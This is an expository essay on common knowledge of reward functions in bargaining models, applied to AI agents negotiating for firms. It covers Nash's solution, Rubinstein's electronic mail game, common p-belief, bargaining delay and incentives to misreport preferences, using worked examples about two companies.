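# Common knowledge of reward functions in models of bargaining between agents

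## The assumption and the setting in which it is made

Many mathematical models of bargaining assume that the agents' reward functions are common knowledge. A reward function assigns a number to each state of the world and each combination of actions, and the agent tries to maximize its total. Economists call this number utility or payoff. Under the assumption, each party knows both reward functions, knows that the other party knows them, and so on without end. The idea that bargainers know each other's preferences goes back at least to 1950, and researchers have also applied it to artificial agents that negotiate for people, companies or states.

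Such agents already do some bargaining. PYMNTS's *Procurement Teams Use AI to Reach Deals Humans Can’t* (2026) describes agents that negotiate supplier contracts for companies. In December 2025, the AI developer Anthropic let its Claude models bargain on behalf of its staff for a week. According to Anthropic's *Project Deal*, each agent had $100 to spend, and together they made 186 deals for goods such as a snowboard and a bag of ping-pong balls. Those agents all came from one developer, and bargaining between agents whose makers are strangers or competitors is a harder case. Loupia's *Les agents IA négocient à votre place* (2026) reports that Anthropic, before sending its own agents into such negotiations, has been asking law firms how they defend a client without crushing the other side.

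### Two firms and a joint project

*Normative Disagreement as a Challenge for Cooperative AI* (Stastny, Lyzhov and colleagues, 2021) formalizes the harder case. In its setting, several principals train machine-learning systems offline and then deploy them into an environment where the systems meet. A principal is the person, company or state on whose behalf an agent bargains, and the counterpart is the other party from one side's point of view. For instance, two companies might each train a negotiating system without first agreeing on how the systems should treat each other.

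Suppose two companies, Alder and Birch, can earn more by building a plant together than by working alone. They have to choose between a northern and a southern site. The table gives each company's gain, in millions, over what it would earn without the project. The numbers come from a small game that Stastny and colleagues call Asymmetric Bach or Stravinsky.

| | Alder | Birch |
|---|---|---|
| Northern site | 4 | 1 |
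| Southern site | 2 | 2 |
| No agreement | 0 | 0 |

Both firms prefer either site to no plant, but Alder wants the north and Birch the south. This is a bargaining problem because several agreements are efficient and the parties disagree about which is best. An agreement is efficient if no change could help one party without hurting the other. The bottom row is the disagreement point, which is what each party gets if they reach no agreement.

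Each figure in the table condenses a stream of rewards over time. In the formal model the world is in some state, both agents act, and a transition rule gives the probability of each possible next state. At every step each agent's reward function yields a number. A policy is an agent's complete rule for choosing actions, and the value of a pair of policies to party i is the expected sum of its rewards, with later rewards counting for less:

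V_i = E[ r_i(0) + γ·r_i(1) + γ²·r_i(2) + … ]

The discount factor γ is at least 0 and less than 1. If the northern plant brings Alder 0.4 million a year and γ is 0.9, its value to Alder is 0.4 / (1 − 0.9), or 4 million.

The firms need a principle for choosing between the sites, and a welfare function, which is a rule that ranks joint outcomes, expresses one. The north ranks higher by the sum of the gains (5 against 4), but the south ranks higher by the gain of the worse-off party (2 against 1). The product of the gains is 4 at either site and 4.5 if the firms toss a fair coin between them, since Alder then expects to gain 3 and Birch 1.5. Principals may train their agents on different but defensible welfare functions, and the agents may then fail to agree. Stastny and colleagues call this normative disagreement and study it in experiments with learning agents.

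Ignorance of rewards can produce the same failure without any normative disagreement. Suppose that both agents maximise the sum of the rewards, but that the southern site is worth 4 to Birch, while Alder's agent believes it is worth 2. Alder's agent computes totals of 5 for the north and 4 for the south, while Birch's agent computes 5 and 6. Each agent holds out for the site with the higher total by its own calculation, and if neither gives way, both get nothing.

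### Knowing and commonly knowing

Philosophers call a fact mutual knowledge when everyone in a group knows it, and common knowledge when everyone also knows that the others know it, knows that they know that the others know it, and so on. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Common Knowledge* (2001), every student arrives for class already knowing that the instructor will be late, though each may think that nobody else knows. At this point the fact is only mutual knowledge. It becomes common knowledge when one student mentions it aloud, even though nobody learns anything new about the instructor.

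If a consultant privately shows Alder and Birch the whole table, each firm knows all the numbers, but Birch may still think it can convince Alder that the northern site is worthless to Birch, because it does not realise that Alder has seen the figures. If the consultant instead puts the table on a screen in front of both firms, Birch knows that Alder has seen them and can no longer expect to mislead it.

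In most negotiations, at least one party has relevant information that only it knows, often its own reward function. Game theorists usually handle this private information with a common prior, a single probability distribution over everyone's private information from which all parties start. For example, Birch's gain from the northern site might be 1 or 3. Birch knows which, Alder knows only that the two are equally likely, and both know that these were the odds before Birch learned its value. The firms no longer need common knowledge of the rewards, but the usual model still assumes common knowledge of the odds. *Collaborative game specification* (Clifton, 2021), a working paper on how agents might settle on a joint model of their situation, therefore counts the prior among the things the agents would have to agree on. Real parties may well start from different priors.

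### The Nash bargaining solution and its inputs

The best-known answer to the question of who should get how much comes from the mathematician John Nash. Nash (1950), in *The Bargaining Problem*, concluded that two rational bargainers should settle on the agreement that maximises the product of their gains over disagreement:

(u₁ − d₁) × (u₂ − d₂)

Here u₁ and u₂ are the two parties' utilities from the agreement, and d₁ and d₂ their utilities at the disagreement point.

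Nash started from conditions that a reasonable solution should meet and showed that only maximizing the product of the parties' utility gains meets them. The solution must be efficient. If the situation is the same for both parties, they must gain equally. If they would choose an agreement from a large set, they must still choose it when other options are removed. Rescaling either party's utility must not change the agreement, because the units carry no meaning.

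The proof sets both disagreement utilities to zero and rescales so that the agreement with the largest product of utilities is at the point (1, 1). No available agreement can then have utilities that add up to more than 2. If one did, a lottery between it and (1, 1), heavily weighted towards (1, 1), would have a product above 1, which contradicts the choice of that point. All the available agreements therefore fit inside a square that is symmetric between the parties and has one side along the line u₁ + u₂ = 2. If everything in that square were available, efficiency and symmetry together would select (1, 1). Going back to the agreements that are actually available removes only options the parties would not have chosen, so (1, 1) remains the solution.

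If Alder and Birch cannot pay each other, the solution is the coin toss. If they can, and each values money in proportion to its amount, they build in the north, where their total gain is largest. Alder then pays Birch 1.5 million, which leaves each with a gain of 2.5 million. Nash derived this equal split of the money profit as a special case.

The calculation needs a list of the possible agreements, the utility of each agreement to each party, and both disagreement utilities. Changing any of these can change the result. If another partner has offered Alder a deal worth 1 million, the solution gives Alder 3 million and Birch 2 million. If there is no such offer but Birch is averse to risk, so that its utility grows with the square root of its money, Alder gets about 3.33 million and Birch about 1.67 million. Neither party can work out both divisions from its own accounts, because the first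 depends on Alder's other offer and the second on Birch's attitude to risk.

How much one party must know about the other also depends on the welfare function. Rescaling Birch's utility function doesn't change which outcome maximises Nash's product, so Alder needs to know the function's shape but not its scale. To maximise the sum, Alder needs to know both. If every million were worth three times as much in Birch's reward function, the sum would be higher for the south (8 against 7), while the Nash solution would still be the coin toss.

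Nash explicitly idealised the bargaining problem by assuming that each bargainer "has full knowledge of the tastes and preferences of the other", and that both are highly rational and equally skilled at bargaining. In his worked example, Bill and Jack barter nine objects without money, and he lists what each object is worth to each of them. In the solution, which maximises the product of their gains, Bill gives Jack a book, a whip, a ball and a bat in return for a pen, a toy and a knife, for net gains of 12 to Bill and 5 to Jack. Bill could not find the solution from his own values alone, because it also depends on Jack's. If the knife were worth 6 to Jack instead of 2, the largest product would come from a different trade, in which Jack keeps the knife and Bill keeps the ball.

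In that sentence, Nash assumes only that each bargainer knows the other's preferences. Later accounts state the assumption more strongly. In *Behavioural Economics*, a set of lecture slides on bargaining, Crawford (2013) says that Nash took the attainable utilities and the disagreement utilities as data and assumed that both were common knowledge. Nash could not have put it precisely in those terms, since the first mathematical analysis of common knowledge that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists dates from 1967. Still, the stronger reading fits his argument. He expected rational bargainers to agree to the solution, which requires each to expect the other to reach the same answer from the same numbers.

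Common knowledge of every utility removes one cause of failed bargaining, but it does not guarantee a deal. Crawford illustrates this with a game, also due to Nash, in which both parties name their demands at the same time. They receive what they asked for if the demands are compatible and the disagreement outcome if they are not. When Alder and Birch divide 5 million this way, any pair of positive demands that add up to 5 million is an equilibrium, meaning that neither firm gains by changing its own demand alone. Each firm knows the other's payoffs but still has to guess which division the other expects.

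Nash's 1950 paper takes the disagreement point as given. His *Two-Person Cooperative Games* (1953) extended the theory to situations in which threats can play a role, while still assuming that the parties could enforce whatever they agreed. This extension requires more shared information, because each party needs to know what the other can do to it and what the other would lose by carrying out the threat.

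### The limitation stated in 2021

Stastny and colleagues list the assumption among the limitations of their work. They gave their agents "a common and correctly-specified model of their environment", which included the other side's rewards. They write that, outside such experiments, two principals may train their agents in different simulators, and that it is hard to get parties to reveal honestly what they want (citing Hurwicz 1972). They conclude that "common knowledge of rewards may be unrealistic".

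The passage runs together three questions that can have different answers:

- Does each agent know the other's rewards?
- Would the principals disclose those rewards honestly?
- Do the two sides share a correct model of their environment?

An agent might learn its counterpart's rewards from past behaviour even if the counterpart's principal disclosed nothing. Two principals might be entirely honest about what they want and still disagree about what an agreement would lead to. They might also agree on every forecast while each hides how much it cares about the result.

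Disclosure is unreliable in the joint project because Alder gains half a million if Birch believes in the rival offer, whether or not the offer exists. A party can also withhold information without lying, and some developers now design agents to do so. *Loyal Agents* (2026) describes a method for training language-model agents to keep their principal's private information from an opponent. The method targets what the opponent could recover from the agent's replies, and it requires the agent to remain truthful. In *How AI Agents Can Negotiate and Transact on the Open Agentic Web* (2026), a demonstration by the IT services company Cognizant, a traveller has a highest price and a hotel a lowest one, and neither necessarily wants the other to know its limit. A fixed program acts as an intermediary, checking the buyer's mandate against the seller's sealed bid to determine whether a deal is possible.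 Both are developers' accounts of their own designs and are little evidence of how common such secrecy will be, but they show that some developers are building for the case that the 2021 model leaves out.

Mechanism design, the branch of economics that constructs rules for people with private information, also often relies on the assumption. *Multi-agent Adaptive Mechanism Design* (2025) calls it a typical component of the field and cites the view that theorists should weaken it because some information is too private to be common knowledge. How much is lost by dropping the assumption depends on the procedure. A second-price auction, in which the highest bidder wins and pays the second-highest bid, does not need it, because bidders do best to bid truthfully whatever they know about one another.

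### What a shared simulator would supply

An environment model describes which states can occur and how actions change them. A simulator is an executable environment model in which principals can train agents and compute outcomes. If Alder and Birch had the same correct simulator, and it included rewards as the 2021 model supposes, each would have the transition rules and both reward functions. Each could then compute the value of any agreement by running the policies it prescribes many times and averaging each firm's total discounted reward across the runs. Running the policies that the firms would follow without a deal gives the disagreement point in the same way. Each firm could then apply Nash's formula, or any other welfare function, and check the other's proposals against the result. One of the algorithms that Stastny and colleagues tested requires the counterpart's rewards even after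 deployment.

Rivals have fairly obvious reasons to keep their simulators private. Alder's simulator would contain its cost estimates and demand forecasts, which are worth money outside this negotiation too. Its reward function would show Birch the worst terms that Alder would still accept. Birch could also use the simulator to train its agent against likely versions of Alder's, until it had an agent that Alder's would give way to. Even if Alder did hand over a simulator, Birch would have to consider whether Alder really used it. Clifton treats the incentive to distort reported models as a central difficulty for agents that try to settle on a common one.

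A firm can share its environment model without sharing its rewards. Alder could give Birch its full forecast of output, prices and wages at each site without saying how it weighs profit against market share, or a safe return against a risky one. Birch would then know what each agreement would lead to, but not how much Alder would value it. Clifton allows for models in which the agents jointly specify how the world would evolve under different agreements, but specify only a probability distribution over each side's utility function.

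Firms can also have common knowledge of each other's reward functions but disagree about the profits to expect. Suppose both firms care only about discounted profit, and this is common knowledge. Alder's simulator yields the figures in the table, while Birch's forecasts half as much profit in the north, which makes the northern site worth 2 to Alder and 0.5 to Birch. If both agents maximize the sum of the gains, Alder's will propose the north and Birch's the south, although neither firm has hidden its aims or misunderstood the other's. This can happen even when both firms act in good faith because, as Clifton notes, agents with different methods of estimation may arrive at different models from the same data.

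The two kinds of knowledge are not always clearly distinct. For example, Birch's wage bill affects its profit, and a modeller can write it into either the state of the environment or Birch's reward function. The numbers in the table are the same either way. But if only Birch knows its wages, sharing "the environment model" discloses them only if they were written into the state.

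## When rewards are known but not commonly known

Alder and Birch might each know both reward functions and share a correct model of the plant, yet still be unsure how much the other knows. Results derived under common knowledge may then not be even approximately right, even if many rounds of knowing that the other knows hold. They are more likely to be approximately right if every round holds with high enough probability.

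### The electronic mail game

Rubinstein (1989), in *The Electronic Mail Game*, described two players who want to coordinate when only one of them learns which situation they are in. Suppose that Alder and Birch must each decide separately whether to invest in a venture. The market is bad with probability 0.51, and a firm that invests in a bad market loses money whatever the other does. It is good with probability 0.49, and the payoffs in a good market, in millions, are as follows, with Alder's first:

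| | Birch invests | Birch stays out |
|---|---|---|
| Alder invests | 2, 2 | −3, 0 |
| Alder stays out | 0, −3 | 0, 0 |

Only Alder learns the state of the market. If the market is good, Alder's computer automatically sends a message to Birch's, and each computer then confirms every message it receives, including confirmations. Each message has a 1% chance of going missing, and the exchange stops when one does. Each firm sees how many messages its own computer has sent and then makes its decision.

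In a good market, the computers send 100 messages on average, counting the one that goes missing. By then each firm knows that the market is good, knows that the other knows, and so on for dozens of rounds. If the good market were common knowledge, it would be an equilibrium for both to invest. In the electronic mail game they never both invest in equilibrium, however many messages get through:

1. If the market is bad, Alder stays out.
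2. If Birch has received no message, the market is bad with a probability of about 99%, so Birch stays out.
3. Suppose Alder has sent one message and received no confirmation. Either the message went missing (a 1% chance) or it arrived and the confirmation went missing (a 0.99% chance). Given that one of these happened, the probability that Birch heard nothing is 50.25%, and in that case Birch stays out. Even if Birch is certain to invest in the other case, Alder's expected payoff from investing is 0.4975 × 2 − 0.5025 × 3, a loss of about half a million. Alder stays out.
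4. If Birch has sent one confirmation and received no reply, it faces the same odds about Alder, so it stays out too. The same reasoning applies after the next message, and after every later one.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Rubinstein's Proof* sets out the induction formally and is the source of the odds of 0.51 and 0.49. The firms' doubt never shrinks because it always concerns the latest message, which is slightly more likely to have been lost than its confirmation.

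The result depends on the payoffs. If investing together brought each firm 3 million and investing alone cost 2 million, Alder could expect to gain about half a million at step 3, provided Birch invests whenever it has received a message. Joint investment would then be an equilibrium. The details of the communication matter less. *Faulty Communication* (Morris, 2002) found that the breakdown persists with more realistic timing of messages, and with more than two players who meet publicly but never all together. The breakdown does not involve lying, since the messages are automatic and true.

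The firms would do better without the confirmations. Suppose Alder's computer sends one message and Birch's cannot reply. Alder is then 99% sure that Birch received it. If Birch invests when it receives the message, Alder expects 0.99 × 2 − 0.01 × 3, or 1.95 million, from investing. Birch knows this, so it is an equilibrium for Alder to invest in a good market and for Birch to invest if the message arrives. *Coordination in an email game without "almost common knowledge"* (2003) studies a version in which a mediator informs both players symmetrically. They can also coordinate there if messages fail rarely enough, given the payoffs.

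### Common p-belief

*Approximating common knowledge with common beliefs* (Monderer and Samet, 1989) proposed a measure that explains the difference. An event is common p-belief if everyone assigns it a probability of at least p, everyone assigns a probability of at least p to everyone doing so, and so on without end. When p is 1, this is essentially common knowledge.

*Approximating Common Knowledge with Common Beliefs* (Oyama, 2015), a set of lecture slides, gives an equivalent definition that avoids the endless list of conditions. An event is p-evident if, whenever it happens, everyone assigns it a probability of at least p. A second event is common p-belief if some p-evident event has happened that leads everyone to assign the second event a probability of at least p. In the version with a single message, the message's arrival is 0.99-evident, because when it arrives Birch is sure that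 it has and Alder is 99% sure. Both firms then know that the market is good, so the good market is common 0.99-belief.

How high p must be depends on the payoffs. Let M be the gain from investing together and L the loss from investing alone. If a firm knows that the market is good and thinks the other will invest with probability q, investing is worthwhile when

q·M − (1 − q)·L ≥ 0, or q ≥ L/(M + L).

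Suppose the good market is common p-belief among firms that know the market when they invest, and p is at least L/(M + L). Then there is an equilibrium in which both invest whenever this common belief holds, because each is confident enough that the other shares it. With M = 2 and L = 3, the threshold is 0.6, and the firms' confidence with the single message is well above it. In the full electronic mail game, a firm whose last message has gone unanswered assigns only a 49.75% probability to the other having received it, and the good market is not common p-belief for any p of one half or more.

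The more each party would lose by wrongly relying on the other, the closer the two must come to common knowledge. If investing alone cost 18 million, the firms would need a common belief of 0.9. If it cost 198 million, they would need 0.99, which a message with a 1% failure rate only just provides.

The result extends to any strict equilibrium, in which a player who deviates alone does strictly worse. Oyama shows that if the payoffs are very likely to be common p-belief, for p close enough to 1, there is an equilibrium in which the players very probably act as they would under common knowledge, even if they start from different priors. An equal split of 5 million in Nash's demand game is a strict equilibrium, so the result applies to it. But the result does not imply that the parties will play that equilibrium. Alder and Birch can still both stay out after the single message, since each does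 best to stay out if it expects the other to.

Checking each link in a chain of beliefs is also not enough. A weaker condition, iterated p-belief, requires that Alder assign at least p to the event, at least p to Birch's assigning it at least p, and so on, with each statement taken separately. Common p-belief requires at every round that both firms assign at least p to what both of them believed at the previous round. According to *Approximate Common Knowledge Revisited*, some events are almost always iterated p-belief, even with p arbitrarily close to 1, but never common r-belief for a given r only slightly above one half. Two firms could therefore assign at least 99% at every link and still lack the common belief they need to invest together.

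### When the buyer is unsure what the seller knows

In the electronic mail game the firms want the same outcome, but in bargaining they also disagree about the terms, and either may gain by waiting. Suppose Birch owns a patent that it cannot use. The patent is worth either 9 million or 6 million to Alder, and only Alder knows which. Birch names a price, Alder accepts or refuses, and after a refusal Birch names another price. Both firms discount the future at the same rate, and it is common knowledge that both can gain from a sale.

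Economists have shown that in this situation the parties trade almost immediately if Birch can make offers in quick succession. If the patent is worth 9 to Alder, Alder can refuse a high price and let Birch conclude that the patent is probably worth only 6 to it. Because the next offer is moments away, Alder loses almost nothing by refusing, so it won't pay much more than 6. Birch anticipates this and quickly drops its price to about 6, a result economists call the Coase property. Alder's private information about its reward function therefore costs Birch money but does not delay the deal.

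*Uncertainty about Uncertainty and Delay in Bargaining* (Feinberg and Skrzypacz, 2005) adds a further uncertainty to this model by assuming that the buyer does not know whether the seller knows the buyer's value. Suppose there are five equally likely cases.

| Number of cases | Value to Alder | Does Birch know the value? |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9 | Yes |
| 2 | 9 | No |
| 2 | 6 | No |

Feinberg and Skrzypacz prove that delay must occur with positive probability, however quickly the offers follow one another. They first assume that there is no delay. An informed Birch can then get almost 9, because once Alder realises that Birch knows the value, it gains nothing by refusing. An uninformed Birch can imitate an informed one for a short time, then lower its price to 6 if Alder keeps refusing. It therefore gets almost 9 when the value is 9 and almost 6 when the value is 6. Across the five cases,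 Birch's receipts add up to almost 3 × 9 + 2 × 6, or 39, which is everything the patent is worth. But when the value is 9, Alder can pretend that it is 6 until an uninformed Birch gives in. Alder then gains almost 3 in each of two cases. Together they would gain almost 45 when only 39 is available, so the assumption must be false.

They also construct an equilibrium with delay. The informed seller starts below 9 and raises its price after each refusal. The uninformed seller randomises between imitating this and asking for 6. A buyer with the high value randomises between accepting and refusing. Because the price rises at the rate of interest, a sale anywhere on the path is worth the same to the seller today. If an uninformed Birch bluffs to the end, it gets the equivalent of a final price of 9 or 6 with equal probability, which averages 7.5. The bluff has to last long enough for 7.5 at the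 end to be worth no more than 6 now, since otherwise an uninformed Birch would never ask for 6. At an interest rate of 10% a year, this takes about 2.3 years. The parties often settle sooner, but this is the longest the bargaining can last with these numbers when offers are very frequent.

The parties can do worse when one of them may have secretly learned the other's reward function. If Alder knows that Birch doesn't know Alder's value, they trade at once for about 6. If it is common knowledge that Birch knows the value is 9, they trade at once for 9. They delay when Alder suspects that Birch knows its value but can't tell.

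The delay depends on the better-informed seller being certain that the value is 9. If it is only 99.9% sure, the delay disappears as offers become more frequent. A seller with any doubt eventually responds to refusals by lowering its price towards 6, so Alder has no reason to pay much more. Only a seller who has ruled out the low value can hold out for 9. This sharp difference between certainty and near-certainty holds only in the mathematical limit, as the time between offers approaches zero. The number of offers that a doubtful seller makes before its price reaches 6 does not fall as its initial confidence rises, so if each offer takes a month to prepare, a nearly certain seller may still hold out for a while.

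The theorem also restricts how the buyer interprets unexpected offers. Feinberg and Skrzypacz note that without those restrictions, there are equilibria in which the buyer takes any surprising price as proof that the seller is uninformed, and the parties trade without delay. Friedenberg's *Bargaining Under Strategic Uncertainty* shows that bargainers may agree late even when they are certain about payoffs, if they are unsure how the other would play after a surprise move.

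### Small differences in belief that select the outcome

Rubinstein's example leads both firms to stay out, but a similar chain of messages can lead them both to invest. Suppose that each message is lost half the time, and that the alternative to the good market is an equally likely excellent market, in which investing is profitable even for a firm that invests alone. In the excellent market, Alder invests and its computer sends nothing. If Birch receives nothing, it assigns the excellent market a probability of two thirds, which is enough for it to invest. If Alder's computer has sent a message and received no reply, Alder assigns a probability of two thirds to the message having been lost, in which case Birch invests. This probability is above the threshold of 0.6, so Alder invests too. The same reasoning applies at each later step in the chain, so both firms always invest.

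After fifty messages, a firm in this chain knows that the market is good, knows that its partner knows this, and so on for as many rounds as a firm in the chain that started from a bad market. Yet the firm in this chain must invest, while the firm in the other chain must stay out. Their actions differ because of a possibility that both firms ruled out many messages ago.

The example is adapted from *A Structure Theorem for Rationalizability with Application to Robust Predictions of Refinements* (Weinstein and Yildiz, 2007), which proves a general version. An action is rationalizable if it is a best response to some belief about the other players, where that belief assumes that they choose best responses too, and so on. When it is common knowledge that the market is good, both investing and staying out are rationalizable, since each is best if the other firm does the same. Weinstein and Yildiz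 show that any rationalizable action can be made the only rationalizable one by replacing the original beliefs with others that match them as closely as one likes, for any finite number of rounds of beliefs about beliefs. The action remains the only rationalizable one if these new beliefs are changed slightly.

Suppose Alder and Birch play the demand game, dividing 5 million by naming demands in whole thousands. Any positive demand below 5 million is rationalizable, because it is the best response to a demand for the rest. If the theorem's conditions hold, small changes in belief can therefore make any such demand the only rational choice. This is true for each firm, so both could demand 4 million and get nothing. Weinstein and Yildiz show in *Robust predictions in infinite-horizon games* that, in repeated games, slightly altered beliefs can make any feasible payoffs the only rationalizable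 ones, provided each player gets at least what it could secure for itself.

The theorem requires every action to be strictly dominant, meaning better than any alternative whatever the others do, under some payoffs that the model allows. Penta (2013), in *On the structure of rationalizability for arbitrary spaces of uncertainty*, points out that this essentially removes all common knowledge about payoffs, and argues that in many settings the test is needlessly demanding. For example, two firms may be unsure of each other's costs while it is common knowledge that neither could profit from building half a plant alone.

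How one measures a small change also matters. Both chains of messages start from a prior that gives the good market a probability of only one half. Weinstein and Yildiz acknowledge that if the prior must put that probability close to one, a chain can still lead the firms to stay out, but none can lead them to invest. They defend their own measure for situations with no earlier stage of commonly known odds, where the prior is just a modeller's way of describing what the parties now believe. That description seems to fit two companies that have never dealt with each other better than two that drew up a forecast together.

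*Robust Predictions in Games with Incomplete Information* (Bergemann and Morris, 2013) fixes the payoffs and the distribution of the unknown facts, then characterises all the outcomes that could arise in equilibrium under any information the players might have. This makes its predictions less precise. In bargaining, the approach might give a range of possible agreements where a model with common knowledge gives one.

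### Agents that reason only a few steps

Real bargainers are unlikely to think through fifty rounds of beliefs about beliefs. Weinstein and Yildiz themselves write that players' beliefs are probably "only partially articulated in their own minds". This threatens the argument, because the possibility at the start of the chain affects the decision only if someone follows every step back to it.

The original electronic mail game, in which 1% of messages go missing, shows how much limits on reasoning could matter. Suppose the simplest kind of firm invests whenever it knows the market is good. A one-step firm chooses its best response to the simplest kind, a two-step firm chooses its best response to a one-step firm, and so on. Each further step of reasoning requires one more message to arrive before both firms invest. Two three-step firms both invest if the first four messages arrive, which happens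 in about 96% of good markets, whereas two fully rational firms never both invest.

It may be enough for players to suspect such limits in each other's reasoning. Heifetz and Kets (2018), in *Robust multiplicity with a grain of naiveté*, drop the assumption that all players can reason without limit, and find that in a class of such models every strict equilibrium survives small changes in beliefs. Germano, Weinstein and Zuazo-Garin (2020), in *Uncertain rationality, depth of reasoning and robustness in games with incomplete information*, vary how confident players are, at each level, that the others are rational. The sensitivity that Weinstein and Yildiz found persists if this confidence stays high at every level, and disappears if it falls towards zero at higher levels. The objection therefore holds against the most extreme results, provided that agents do stop reasoning or lose confidence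 in one another's reasoning.

This objection has less force against results that need only one or two steps of reasoning. A firm that would gain 2 million from joint investment and lose 300 million by investing alone has good reason to stay out if there is a 1% chance that its partner did not get the message, and it can see this without thinking about confirmations of confirmations. The delay that Feinberg and Skrzypacz found also comes from a single uncertainty about what the other side knows. Their equilibrium requires the parties to randomise in exact proportions, which real bargainers probably wouldn't manage, but the motives behind it are simple. An uninformed seller gains by acting as if it knew the buyer's value, and a buyer who values the patent highly gains by acting as if its value were low.

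## Incentives to misreport preferences

If two agents do not know each other's rewards, their principals could disclose them. Alder and Birch could each submit a reward function to a jointly run program, which would compute Nash's solution from the two reports. This would recreate the conditions of the 2021 model only if both firms reported honestly. Economists call a procedure incentive compatible if no party gains by misreporting its private information. According to the Nobel Prize's *Popular information*, Leonid Hurwicz introduced this idea in 1972, in the work that Stastny and colleagues cite.

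### Hurwicz's theorem

Hurwicz studied exchange economies, in which traders start out with some goods and swap them. A procedure asks all the traders for their preferences and then redistributes the goods. In the form given by Postlewaite and Schmeidler (2018), in *The Hurwicz Program, Past and Suggestions for the Future*, his theorem is that no procedure can guarantee all of the following:

- Honest reporting is a dominant strategy, meaning that it is best for each trader whatever the others report.
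- The outcome is efficient.
- No trader ends up worse off than with the goods it started with.

Suppose a firm called Alder owns a machine that is worth 2 million to it and 4 million to another firm, Birch. An efficient procedure must transfer the machine, and if neither firm may lose, the price must be between 2 and 4 million. Call the price when both firms tell the truth the honest price. If Birch instead claims that the machine is worth only 2.1 million to it, the procedure must still transfer the machine, but for at most 2.1 million. Birch therefore gains by lying if the honest price is above 2.1 million. Similarly, Alder can claim that the machine is worth 3.9 million to it, and gains by lying if the honest price is below 3.9 million. Any price meets at least one of these conditions, so under any such procedure at least one firm has a reason to lie.

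Hurwicz's traders exchange divisible goods, but the reasoning is similar. A trader who exaggerates how much it values its own goods rules out the trades that favour the other side, and an efficient procedure has to choose from those that remain.

According to Ledyard (1978), *Incentive compatibility and incomplete information*, Hurwicz proved that there is an economy in which every such procedure gives someone a reason to lie. Hurwicz and Walker (1990), in *On the Generic Nonoptimality of Dominant-Strategy Allocation Mechanisms*, showed that the problem is widespread. They considered procedures in which honesty is always a dominant strategy and a small change in the reports changes the outcome only slightly. Unless the participants can be split into groups with no potential conflicts between them, every procedure of this kind gives inefficient outcomes on an open dense set of preferences.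 This means that any preferences with an efficient outcome have others arbitrarily close to them with an inefficient one, and that an inefficient outcome stays inefficient under any small enough change in preferences. The result covers exchange economies with any number of traders and goods. However, it does not measure the loss, and an open dense set can have a low probability.

### Misreporting to the Nash solution

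Economists have worked out in some detail what agreement results under Nash's solution when everyone lies, a question Hurwicz's theorem does not answer. Kıbrıs (2008), in *Cooperative Game Theoretical Approaches to Negotiation and Group Decision*, gives the example of a country that negotiates with the European Union over the tariff it will charge on European goods while it prepares to join. The country wants a high tariff and the Union a low one, so they are in effect dividing one unit, with x going to the country and 1 − x to the Union. Both get nothing if the talks fail.

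Suppose the country is risk-averse and its true utility is √x, while the Union's is 1 − x. If both report honestly, Nash's solution maximises √x·(1 − x), and the country gets a third. If the country instead reports that its utility is x, the solution maximises x·(1 − x), and the country gets half.

The honest country gets less because Nash's solution balances proportional gains and losses. At an equal split, giving the country one more hundredth of the unit raises its utility, √x, by about 1% but lowers the Union's by 2%, so the product of their utilities grows if the Union gets more. If the country reports its utility as x, the same transfer raises its reported utility by 2%, and the equal split maximizes the product.

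The Union can also misreport. The table shows the country's share for each pair of reports.

| | Union reports 1 − x | Union reports √(1 − x) |
|---|---|---|
| Country reports x | 1/2 | 2/3 |
| Country reports √x | 1/3 | 1/2 |

The country gets more by reporting x, and the Union by reporting 1 − x, whatever the other reports. *Distortion of preferences and the Nash theory of bargaining* (Crawford and Varian, 1979) established the general result that, under Nash's solution, each party's dominant strategy is to report the least concave utility function that fits its known ranking of the outcomes. A function is concave if each additional unit adds no more utility than the one before. With a single good that both parties want more of, the least concave function is a straight line, so both parties report straight lines and divide the good equally, whatever their true attitudes to risk.

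This result assumes that the parties can report only concave functions, which is reasonable if everyone knows that neither likes risk. Claiming to like risk would not help the country anyway. If the Union reports 1 − x and the parties can agree on lotteries, Nash's solution would then be a coin toss for the whole unit, which a risk-averse country likes less than getting half for certain.

The lies do little harm here, because any division of a single good is efficient and the parties reach the equal split without knowing each other's attitudes to risk. But a party can also misreport its forecast of an agreement's results, or its disagreement utility, as Alder would by inventing a rival offer. If Alder and Birch are dividing 5 million and both falsely claim an outside offer of 3 million, the program finds no worthwhile agreement, and the firms lose the whole 5 million.

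### Several goods

When there are several goods, a party can also lie about which goods it prefers, and it no longer has a dominant strategy. Sobel (1981), in *Distortion of Utilities and the Bargaining Problem*, nonetheless found equilibria with attractive outcomes. Suppose the parties each start with half of every good and then trade at prices that balance supply and demand. Sobel proved that any division they could reach this way with their true preferences is also an equilibrium outcome when they misreport their preferences and Nash's solution divides the goods based on those reports. The same is true for a class of similar solutions.

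For example, suppose Alder and Birch divide one load of steel and one load of timber. At equal prices, Alder would spend three quarters of its budget on steel and Birch three quarters on timber, so Alder would get three quarters of the steel and one quarter of the timber. The firms can reach the same division through the program if both report linear utilities that value a load of steel and a load of timber equally. Many divisions then maximise the product of the reported utilities, and the program can pick the one that both firms propose.

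Neither firm can gain by changing its report. Nash's solution always gives a party at least half of the highest utility that it reports it could get. Since Birch falsely reports one unit of utility per load, it must receive at least one load of goods in total. That leaves at most one load for Alder, whatever Alder reports, and Alder already has its favourite bundle of that size.

*Misrepresentation of Utilities in Bargaining* (Kıbrıs, 2002) extends the result to any number of parties who trade private goods, provided that every party prefers having some of each good to going without any one of them. Kıbrıs finds a similar result for public goods. He also warns that other equilibria of the misreporting game can be inefficient.

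Finding one of the good equilibria requires information that the firms may not have. Alder and Birch have to report the same exchange rate between steel and timber, and the rate that balances supply and demand depends on both firms' true preferences. If neither knows the other's preferences, it is unclear how they would arrive at matching lies. But with a single good, each firm can work out its best report without knowing anything about the other.

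### Honesty on average

In the machine example, Birch gains by claiming a value of 2.1 million only because the machine is worth less than that to Alder. If it were worth 3 million to Alder, Birch would lose a profitable purchase by telling the same lie. A firm that is unsure of the other's value might therefore do best on average by being honest, even if honesty is not a dominant strategy.

*Efficient Mechanisms for Bilateral Trading* (Myerson and Satterthwaite, 1983) shows that this is still not enough for efficiency. Suppose Alder's cost of giving up the machine and Birch's value for it are independent, and each is equally likely to be any amount between 0 and 1 million. Each firm knows its own number, and both know the odds. The paper requires only that honesty be best on average for each firm if the other is honest, that each firm expect not to lose by taking part, and that no outsider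 contribute money. It proves that no procedure meeting these conditions can produce a sale exactly when Birch's value exceeds Alder's cost.

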